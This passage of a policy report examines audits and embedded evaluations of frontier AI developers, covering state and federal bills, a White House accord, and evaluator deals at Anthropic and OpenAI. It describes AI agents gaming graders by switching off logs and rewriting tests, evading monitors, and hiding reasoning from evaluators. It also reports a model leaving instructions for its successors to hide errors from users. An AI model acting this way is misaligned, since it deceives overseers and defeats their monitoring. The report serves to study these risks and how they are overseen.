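- They can't audit a company if they have any financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Reasonable payment for the audit doesn't count as such a tie.

- They can't audit their own work, including a control or assessment they designed for the client.

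- Nobody working on an audit may seek or negotiate a job with the client until their part in it is over.

- They can't assign someone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit as the client's employee in the previous 12 months.

An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law has no such waiting period, so an auditor can begin job talks with a client within days of signing the report.

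Licensed accountants and their firms still have to register, but they count as meeting these independence rules if they comply with their own profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This treatment makes entry easier for the big accounting firms.

The auditor's report must describe what the auditor found, how to fix any deficiency, and whether the client followed its internal safety standards. It must also list the limits of the audit, including gaps in access. If a covered audit were as short as SecureBio's four days with Astra, that would be the kind of limit to list. The report goes to the client, but AB 1405 doesn't require the client or the auditor to publish it. Someone who suspects misconduct can report an auditor to the agency, which can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

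Trade groups had earlier complained that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession and lacked standards of conduct. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded from such remarks that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the absence of rules on who may conduct them. AB 1405 sets many of those rules, so that objection should be weaker after 2029. Opposition will probably continue, since BSA still called a state framework for IVOs premature after winning the August amendments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told CIO Dive that the laws are a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits".

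On the day California's laws were signed, OpenAI called them a step in the right direction and said it would prefer independent technical assessments to be required at the federal level. CIO Dive's account of the statement mentions no support for compulsory assessments in California, where the scheme is voluntary, or for any particular bill in Congress, although OpenAI had supported Illinois's compulsory audit a few months earlier.

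### Model behaviour in the California laws

Neither law mentions alignment, loss of control or a model's inclinations. The first version of SB 813 would have required applicants to explain how they would mitigate specific risks, including cyber-attacks, weapons, "malign persuasion", and "artificial intelligence model autonomy and exfiltration" (exfiltration means that a model's parameters leave the developer's control, for example because the model copies itself elsewhere). The final law has no list of risks.

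SB 813 requires only that a verifier can assess "the risks posed by an AI system or model" and choose suitable metrics. That phrase is broad enough to cover the risk of a model evading control, so the agency could recognise a group that specialises in alignment evaluations, but it could also recognise one that measures only how much a model helps hackers. The criteria due by 2028 will matter more here than the statute, and the safety experts in the working groups could argue for including propensities in them.

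AB 1405 offers less room for this because its audits concern a company's controls, and the auditor reports on whether the company followed its own standards. As in Illinois, a developer that never promised an alignment test won't fail the audit for not doing one.

### Virginia's study and the first federal draft

Virginia decided to study, before regulating, whether credible auditors exist, an approach the trade group CCIA recommended to Illinois. The study, under SB 384, does not require developers to submit a model to anyone.

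In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act for comment on 4 June 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The 269-page draft also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI announced its opposition within hours.

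Under the draft, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, and large frontier developers would have to retain one. According to the sponsors' summary, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, the IVO would verify that a company complies with its framework and "ensure the adequacy of the framework and procedures". The second task goes beyond the Illinois audit, in which a developer with a weak framework can receive a clean report. IVOs would conduct audits twice a year and be shielded from liability, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. ArcaMax reports that developers would also have to explain in their frameworks how they manage the risk of a model circumventing oversight during internal use.

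The Great American AI Act remained a discussion draft. Obernolte and Trahan turned its frontier section into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported.

### Two kinds of outside check in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require all large developers to have an outside auditor check their compliance. Only very large developers would also need a separate, licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) to judge whether their precautions are good enough.

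| | Compliance auditor | Licensed IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers need one? | Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| Main question | Has the company substantially complied with its own framework? | Are its framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation adequate? |
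| How often? | Every year | At least every six months |
| Federal licence | Not needed | Needed, from the Commerce Department |
| Access | Materials, records, staff and systems, as reasonably necessary | The same |
| When the duty starts | One year after enactment | One year after the department licenses the first IVO able to take clients |

The rule in the last row handles the shortage of verifiers better than a fixed date would, because no developer has to hire an IVO before one exists. But it also lets a department postpone the duty indefinitely by not licensing anyone.

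An IVO would judge whether a company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. Honest verifiers could disagree widely. For example, one who expects a model to speed up cancer research could accept a risk that another finds intolerable.

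The IVO's remit covers loss of control because the bill's definition of "catastrophic risk", like California's, includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, with the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage. The IVO must consider a company's internal use of its models as well as their release. The bill also counts any loss of control as a reportable incident, whereas California's SB 53 counts it only if someone dies or is injured.

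The bill doesn't require the IVO to run an alignment evaluation, but the benefit-and-risk test gives it a strong reason to want one. Suppose Larkfield grows large enough to need an IVO. Its framework, which satisfied the Illinois auditor, sets a threshold for Cedar's ability to escape supervision but doesn't measure how often Cedar tries. Because the IVO has to consider the probability of a catastrophe, it needs either an estimate of how often Cedar tries or good evidence that Larkfield's safeguards would stop it. If Larkfield has neither, the IVO can report a material weakness and recommend alignment tests, which the Illinois auditor had no mandate to do. Access to "systems" probably lets the IVO run Cedar itself. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal was more explicit, and would give evaluators access to a developer's most capable models.

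Other parts of the bill focus more on capabilities. A framework's thresholds concern whether a model "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk", much as in California and the EU. The bill's list of what a framework must cover omits the discussion draft's item on models circumventing oversight. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for IVO assessments, which could require alignment tests or leave that choice to each verifier.

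### What would follow a bad assessment

The IVO would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate over a draft the government never saw. The developer would then have 14 days to describe how it will respond to the recommendations, and the IVO would have seven more days to give a signed opinion on whether that response is enough. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. If an official thought the developer had redacted too much, the department could review the redactions. The department could also see the full report on request, which Illinois's attorney general may not be able to do.

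A developer that refuses access, fails to hire an IVO or misrepresents its response faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The bill doesn't clearly penalise a company for rejecting the IVO's advice and saying so. The department has to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and these might cover such cases. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary may suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

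Fathom welcomed the bill but wants the government to have more powers between those extremes, so it can press companies to fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. Without such powers, a verifier that finds a serious but slow-moving weakness in Cedar could repeat the same recommendation every six months.

According to BillTrack50, the FRONTIER Act would override state laws that impose new substantive duties on AI developers for risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but states would keep their powers to protect consumers and minors. The Illinois audit requirement would probably be overridden. A developer with $2 billion in revenue would still need a federal compliance audit but would not need an IVO.

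In September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with referral to committee as its last recorded step. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The lesson of the credit-rating agencies

Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so a testing method written into statute would soon be out of date. He wants verifiers to compete to develop better methods, while the government holds them "accountable for real-world outcomes". Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likewise praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of putting detailed technical standards into law. Evaluation awareness supports their argument, because a test loses much of its value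 once models learn to recognise it, and Congress would be slow to replace the test.

Scholl replies that verifiers would compete for clients, who want speed, low cost and a good result. He compares verifiers with the credit-rating agencies before the financial crash of 2008. Banks packaged loans and paid an agency to rate the packages. If an agency's analyst refused to give the top rating, the bank took its business to a more compliant competitor. The government had certified the agencies, as it would certify IVOs. But any punishment for inaccurate ratings was years away and too small to threaten an agency's survival, while losing a client hurt the agency immediately.

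Buyers don't necessarily push developers to choose strict verifiers. Someone who buys a building wants it to meet a strict fire code because a fire would destroy their own property. But Scholl thinks that because most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on other people, some buyers of AI would see a lenient verifier as a sign that the developer is concentrating on useful features.

A ban on fees that depend on the result does little to answer him, because a verifier that receives the same fee whatever it finds can still worry about next year's contract. California has such a ban for its verifiers. The FRONTIER Act has one only for compliance auditors, and leaves the rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest to the Commerce Department. In an invented example, a verifier earns $5 million a year from Larkfield. If it writes a harsh report, there is a 30 per cent chance that Larkfield will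 hire a rival next time, an expected loss of $1.5 million. If it writes a lenient one, there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will discover the fault and that it will lose its licence, which is worth $60 million. That is an expected loss of $600,000, so the verifier has a financial reason to be lenient.

Repeat checks can reverse that result. The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department order extra assessments at any time to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings. If this raised the chance of discovery to 5 per cent, leniency would have an expected cost of $3 million, making an honest report cheaper. The department must also revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified fall short of the standard, even if nothing has gone wrong yet, unless the verifier spotted the problem and the developer ignored adequate advice. These powers are the bill's best answer to Scholl. But they require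 the department to have enough skilled staff to repeat the work, and much of the appeal of private verifiers is that governments lack such staff.

The threat of losing a licence is also weaker if there are few verifiers. Scholl points out that governments have avoided putting large accounting firms out of business for fear of leaving too few. If only three organisations held a federal licence, revoking one would raise the same concern. Licensing 20 would make revocation easier, but a developer that found one verifier too strict could then choose from 19 others.

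The bill's immunity clause makes Scholl's problem worse. People harmed in a catastrophe couldn't sue the IVO that assessed the model, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Perhaps no firm would do the work without this protection, since one claim could exceed everything it owned, but Congress would be removing a penalty from a system whose critics already think the penalties are too small. Hadfield and Clark's proposal to let verifiers fine developers would help with a different weakness. A verifier could then act against a client without giving up the contract, though the client could still leave afterwards.

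Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a verifier. Scholl objects that it would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the science. It would end competition for clients, but a government could make verifiers compete for assignments by giving more work to those whose findings hold up when others repeat the evaluations. Neither California nor the FRONTIER Act provides for this. Under the federal bill, the developer hires its own IVO, though the government would at least see when it switched to another.

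In California, hiring a verifier is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes every strict verifier can go without one. Under the first version of SB 813, a certificate would have brought a presumption of reasonable care in court. Legislators dropped that presumption, which weakened the incentive to use a verifier but also reduced what a developer could gain from a lenient one.

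## The White House accord and Anthropic's agreement with METR

While the FRONTIER Act waited in committee, AI companies made new promises. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on the industry to slow the progress of its models. The first step in his plan was to let outside evaluators work inside AI companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, and he committed Anthropic to taking it. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI signed agreements with four groups in November, but thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they fall short of Altman's pledge.

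Six days after the essay, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explained that embedded evaluators, unlike ordinary ones, could watch a model develop during training, follow the company's decisions about building and releasing it, and talk directly to employees. They could then check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Anthropic admitted that nobody had yet set standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

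The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call to slow down, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it. Before the end of the month, people on both sides had signed an agreement on outside checks.

### What the six companies signed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, is one page long. Besides Trump and Amodei, the signatories were Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, as ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* lists them. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length. Each company promises four things:

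1. It will have internal controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment", in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

2. An internal team will check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.

3. The company will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will carry out "independent assessments" to establish whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

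4. An independent committee of the board will oversee all this and receive reports from the internal teams and the outsider.

In the accord, the companies promise to monitor "alignment", and they say in the preamble that they need controls to ensure their technology "behaves as intended". This wording is narrower than NPR's description of the accord as a pledge to monitor whether AI systems follow human intentions and values. "Intended" presumably means intended by the developer, so a company has considerable freedom to decide what counts as misbehaviour.

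Alignment appears in the first promise, which the company carries out itself. Under the third promise, an outside evaluator examines the company's controls but doesn't have to test a model. This still goes further than the Illinois audit in one respect, because the evaluator has to say whether the controls work, while an Illinois auditor reports on whether a company followed its framework.

How much the evaluator learns about alignment depends on which controls the company has. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, signed the accord and relied on a monitor to catch its agent Cedar switching off its own logs. The evaluator could tell Cedar to try this 200 times and count how often the monitor raised an alarm. This would be a good test of the monitor, but it wouldn't show how often Cedar tries it without being told. If Larkfield's main control were instead an alignment evaluation before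 each release, she would have to judge whether its scenarios were realistic and whether Cedar had recognised them as tests. Her work would then bear much more directly on what Cedar is inclined to do.

According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signatories didn't choose a common auditor or testing method, but they agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She argues that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of vastly different rigour. One could hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was checking. Avani Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance, so she would benefit from stricter rules, but her reading of the text is right. The EU code does define independence, although its definition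 is open to dispute.

### A signatory that does nothing

The accord does not penalise companies that never hire an outside evaluator. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing".

State law could penalize some failures to keep the promise. California's attorney general could enforce it against a company that had copied it into its safety framework. If a company falsely claimed to have had an outside assessment, he could try the consumer-protection law he is using against OpenAI. State law would be harder to use against a company that signed the accord and then said nothing more about it. The signatories accept that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

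### The dispute over publication

The public learns only what an outside evaluator is allowed to publish. In the second week of October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared the findings could reveal trade secrets. A person familiar with the labs' dealings told Reuters that the argument is hard to settle because information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging how risky its model is.

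For example, if Anthropic had found a cheap training method that made Claude better at long tasks, a competitor would want to know about it. If an evaluator thought the method also rewarded Claude for hiding its mistakes, she could hardly explain her worry without describing the method.

METR published its own terms on 14 October. It proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish their assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Under its policy, METR also keeps the right to tell readers whether a company has removed anything and whether any finding depends significantly on the missing material.

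Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. Another person told Reuters that the company had recently become more open in the negotiations.

### Six METR employees inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Six METR employees have desks and company hardware at Anthropic and can use internal systems on roughly the same terms as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, according to Clubic.

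Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the network itself) from METR. It worries that architecture details could leak, because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share these details, after internal approval, when the stakes really justify it. METR therefore has to request them, and Anthropic decides whether to share them.

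Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risk levels, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides fixed in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has cut too much, it can say so publicly without revealing what was cut. METR's staff are bound by confidentiality agreements, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

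The right to complain gives METR some leverage. If METR announced that Anthropic had removed the main evidence for a finding about deception, journalists and regulators would ask why. But readers would have to take METR's word for how important the evidence was, and METR might hesitate to complain often about a company whose goodwill it needs for the next assessment.

The agreement covers much of what METR had asked for. METR told Reuters (*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*) that its report will openly describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work. Neither Reuters nor Clubic mentions a guarantee that conversations with staff will stay private, or a deadline for Anthropic to finish its redactions. Engineers may say less if their managers could learn what they said, and a report on a model is much less useful if it appears after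 the model's successor has been released.

METR's only announced power is to publish. It can't delay a release, and Anthropic entered the arrangement voluntarily.

### Anthropic's three tiers

METR's access is the most generous of three levels that Anthropic is developing for evaluators.

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | Right to publish | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What Anthropic provides for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
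| 2 | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions the evaluator can publicly dispute | Nobody named so far |
| 3 | Roughly what an employee on the risk assessment teams sees | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

SecureBio, the nonprofit that had four days of access to OpenAI's Astra, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. It had already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic says that after this review it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish.

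Starting new evaluators on a low tier is reasonable because Anthropic wants to see whether they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills. But Anthropic also decides who moves up. If a biologist at SecureBio found a serious flaw in the chapter, she would need Anthropic's consent to publish it, shortly before Anthropic considered whether to expand her organisation's access. Unless Anthropic disclosed that it had refused consent, the public couldn't tell whether a first-tier evaluator had found nothing or wasn't allowed to say what she had found.

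Anthropic's planned work with Accenture is larger. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, is due to test models and their safeguards, attack them to find weaknesses, and conduct alignment assessments. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic announced the partnership in September as a step towards embedded evaluation with access comparable to an employee's. As of mid-October, METR was the only evaluator in the third tier, and Anthropic said its other partnerships were at an early stage with more limited access.

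Faculty's independence is doubtful. Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally, but it is paying Accenture directly for the first phase. NPR found that Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, under which it promotes Anthropic's tools to other firms. A consultancy of that size might survive losing one client and so pass a test of financial independence, but it would still have a commercial reason to avoid telling its other clients that Claude misbehaves. NPR noted that neither company's press release addressed this potential conflict.

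### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it concedes that the parallel isn't perfect. A bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so the examiners work on its premises to notice dangerous risk-taking before it harms the public.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Employee-level access also gives evaluators as much to read as an employee has, including risk reviews, training records, incident reports and test results. A team of six that also designs its own evaluations would spend most of its time keeping up with this material, and some of it would go unreviewed. Krell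 still prefers the arrangement to having none, but he wants the number of evaluators to grow as the models become more capable.

He's right that six people can't check everything, but they are probably enough to find a common fault or to test a particular argument in a risk report. If they read 300 randomly chosen records of an agent's work, they have about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one example of something that happens in one record out of a hundred. For the same chance of seeing something that happens once in 100,000 records, they would need to read about 300,000. They could use AI to search that many, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did, but those investigators' AI analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. Six people are therefore too few to show that something rare and serious never happened.

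A bigger weakness in the comparison is that bank examiners work for a public authority, which can order a bank to change its conduct. The bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't dismiss them, whereas Anthropic chose METR and can decline its advice. Hiring 60 more evaluators would answer most of Krell's objection but wouldn't fix this weakness.

Some critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, also say METR isn't truly independent of Anthropic because both have ties to the AI safety movement. METR takes no funding from the large AI companies, but it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of their staff. METR itself discloses that its need for access to unreleased models encourages "a cordial relationship" with the developers. Its reviews of Anthropic have included sharp criticism, and these ties don't prove that it is lenient, but they are a good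 reason to want a second embedded evaluator with a different background. Anthropic is in early discussions with several organisations, including Hugging Face, which Nvidia has bought.

### What METR can learn about alignment

None of the announced terms requires METR to run an alignment evaluation, but the access would be well suited to one, starting with access to the models' training. Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), says it is hard to tell whether a company's training has simply taught its models to game alignment benchmarks. An outsider who sees only the final scores can't tell. An embedded evaluator may be able to search the training material for scenarios that resemble the test. If she finds thousands of them, a perfect score is much weaker evidence of alignment.

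The evaluator can also study how Claude behaves when it works for Anthropic's staff. If an agent left a mistake out of its summary or worked around a restriction on a real project, the record might show it. She could compare how often this happens in real work and in Anthropic's tests. A much higher rate in real work would suggest that the tests are too easy or that the model behaves better when a task looks like a test.

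Conversations with staff are also valuable, because researchers know which of their experiments went badly. When METR reviewed the report on Opus 4.6, it learned of one experiment's flaws only from private correspondence with Anthropic.

The closed categories leave some gaps. Without customer data, METR can't read what Claude does in a customer's accounts department or hospital, which may be very different from what it does in an AI laboratory. If a customer's agent used a manager's password, METR would probably learn of it only if Anthropic had written the case up internally. The bar on privileged material could hide part of an incident's record if the company's lawyers led the investigation. The lack of access to architecture details could matter too, because architecture affects how much a model can work out without writing anything down. That was one of the points on which METR had questioned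 Anthropic's reasoning about Opus 4.6.

Even with more access, evaluators would lack an agreed method for interpreting the evidence. Cotra writes that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could cleanly check. She therefore thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, and wants the evidence to be public so researchers can work out what the standards should be. An accountant's signature is useful to people who never see a company's books because accountants agree on how to read them. Evaluators don't yet agree on how to read a model's reasoning traces, so a conclusion from METR with most of the evidence removed would be much less useful.

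### What METR had published by December 2026

METR appears to have published nothing under the embedded agreement by early December 2026, though it published several assessments of Anthropic that autumn under other terms.

In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, mainly to judge whether the model could dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR didn't try to assess the model's alignment. A month later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) addressed alignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They had started the review before the embedded agreement and expected different terms in future.

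METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) went much deeper. Over 11 weeks, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work began well before the embedded arrangement and is separate from it.

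| METR's work | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Opus 5.5, September | The model, through an API for 10 business days, and other evidence | Could review and edit it; METR approved the final version |
| Misalignment review, October | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact it; made no redactions |
| Study of AI research speed, November | Extensive internal data, interviews with staff | Could redact anything non-public; METR could disclose this |
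| Embedded agreement, from October | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see | No veto; redactions only in agreed categories |

In the November study, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions by arguing that explaining exactly what drives the acceleration would be commercially damaging and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

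METR could still disagree with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic might be able to make similar cuts under the embedded agreement, because it considers details of training and computing power commercially sensitive. McCandlish's argument is weaker for most evidence about alignment. For example, a record of Claude switching off a monitor would be of little help to a competitor, although Anthropic might reasonably remove details of how the monitor works. If METR's first embedded report contains such records, outside researchers will be able to judge whether its conclusions follow from the evidence.

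## OpenAI's alignment assessments by outside groups

On 16 November 2026, the day California sued it, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls them its pilot "embedded assessors". According to the passages that thezvi quotes, their first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use. State laws don't require anyone to test alignment, and the EU code leaves open whether outside evaluators must test it.

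OpenAI said the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord, ITPro reports. Thezvi finds this plausible but points out that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. The accord commits OpenAI only to having an outsider assess whether its controls work, so the company could satisfy it with a programme that falls well short of the pledge.

### Apollo's case for working inside

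Apollo Research argued in September that outside evaluators should have access like an employee's. Until recently, they often tested only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. First, a misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company long before release, for instance by poisoning the training of its successor. Second, many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where a model runs. The third reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested.

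Apollo's main example is the Hugging Face attack, which it says no test of a final checkpoint could have caught. The facts support this, because most of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. An evaluator who waited for the release version would never have seen that model.

The example shows that outsiders need unreleased models and internal records, but an evaluator could in principle study both from her own office. The argument about procedures better supports working on site, because to find out whether a monitor covers every internal use, she has to ask the people who run it and follow up on their answers. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had a stake in the conclusion.

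### What each group examines

Apollo plans to send six people for four months. They will look for "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment, or the mechanisms that control them. OpenAI has given them four claims to assess:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.

2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring subversion out.

3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.

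4. If a model reasoned its way to subversion, someone could detect that reasoning.

The claims depend on one another. If a model can plan subversion without leaving readable reasoning, a record of internal use that shows no subversion is much less reassuring, because it may not show what happened. Clean test results are also weaker evidence, because the model may have recognised the tests without writing this down. The same doubt applies to the study with Apollo described in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), in which o3's covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent.

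Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims.

METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far for misaligned behaviour, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. METR can query checkpoints, read transcripts from training and testing, and see the monitoring records. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it, so it can follow up anything odd it finds.

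Suppose a run produced a million transcripts and the monitor flagged 400 of them, all correctly. METR could read 1,000 of the unflagged transcripts at random. If two showed real misbehaviour, the monitor had probably missed around 2,000 cases and caught about one in six. This estimate would be very rough because it is based on only two cases, but nobody could make one from the flagged transcripts alone.

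OpenAI concedes in a footnote, quoted by Mother Jones, that this assessment is "less expansive" than the one METR proposed in October, which aimed to determine the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's agents. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a separate assessment of the company's monitoring.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. The lab's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work starting in early December. The reviewers want to know how well the company's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating. They get access to a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use, and to the models' raw reasoning. They can also read selected evaluations, many transcripts from earlier runs, and the documents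 in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe.

Transluce may run its own tests on the same models, which gives it a way to check OpenAI's tests. If a model never lied in OpenAI's deception test but lied in 5 per cent of Transluce's scenarios, OpenAI's test would be missing some deception. But Transluce sees only "select" evaluations, so it could find all of those sound while a poor one went unreviewed. It expects to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, though the two sides haven't settled the details.

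Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to monitor training runs, find faults and improve alignment. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

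Goodfire's work could still be valuable for alignment, particularly for detecting evaluation awareness. But OpenAI has described Goodfire's job mostly as helping OpenAI repair its models, which is different from telling the public whether they are safe.

### Checking whether training rewarded subversion

Apollo can test much of its first claim, that training did not give models an incentive to subvert, by comparing scores. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo will receive relevant code and datasets, as well as results from reinforcement learning runs with the rewards and any available reasoning traces, and will be able to query intermediate checkpoints.

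Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, makes the same claim about its agent Cedar and gives an evaluator the same access. In one training task, Cedar has to repair a program until it passes a set of tests. A monitor logs each command, but the grader looks only at whether the tests pass. Cedar attempts the task 1,000 times:

| What Cedar did | Attempts | Average reward (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
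| Left the log running and tried to repair the program | 990 | 0.50 |
| Switched off the log and rewrote the tests | 10 | 0.90 |

The average score across all attempts is about 0.504. Training strengthens behaviour that scores above the average, so Cedar will switch off the log more often as training goes on, unless something else penalises it. Nobody at Larkfield wanted this, but the grader they wrote didn't take the log into account.

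The evaluator can look for such incentives in three ways. She can search the transcripts for attempts to evade the monitor and compare their rewards with those of honest attempts at the same task. She can give the same task to checkpoints from early, middle and late in training to see whether the behaviour becomes more common. She can also write a few subversive attempts herself and run them through the grader. If they score highly, the incentive exists even if Cedar never discovered it.

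The evidence would support Larkfield's claim if subversive attempts consistently scored lower than honest ones, later checkpoints were no worse than earlier ones, and the grader marked down the planted attempts. It would refute the claim if, on some task, switching off the log scored higher and the rate of doing so rose from 1 per cent to 20 per cent over the run.

Mixed results are harder to interpret. If subversion is rewarded but doesn't spread, some other part of training may be suppressing it. If it spreads where it isn't rewarded, Cedar may have learned on other tasks to treat monitors as obstacles. To find the cause, Larkfield could correct the suspect grader, train Cedar again and see whether the behaviour disappears. This would be expensive, and an evaluator who can only query existing checkpoints can't do it herself.

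UA.News reports that OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during its training for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. The finding doesn't show which rewards, if any, encouraged this behaviour. If Apollo had access to the rewards and the checkpoints, it could try to find out.

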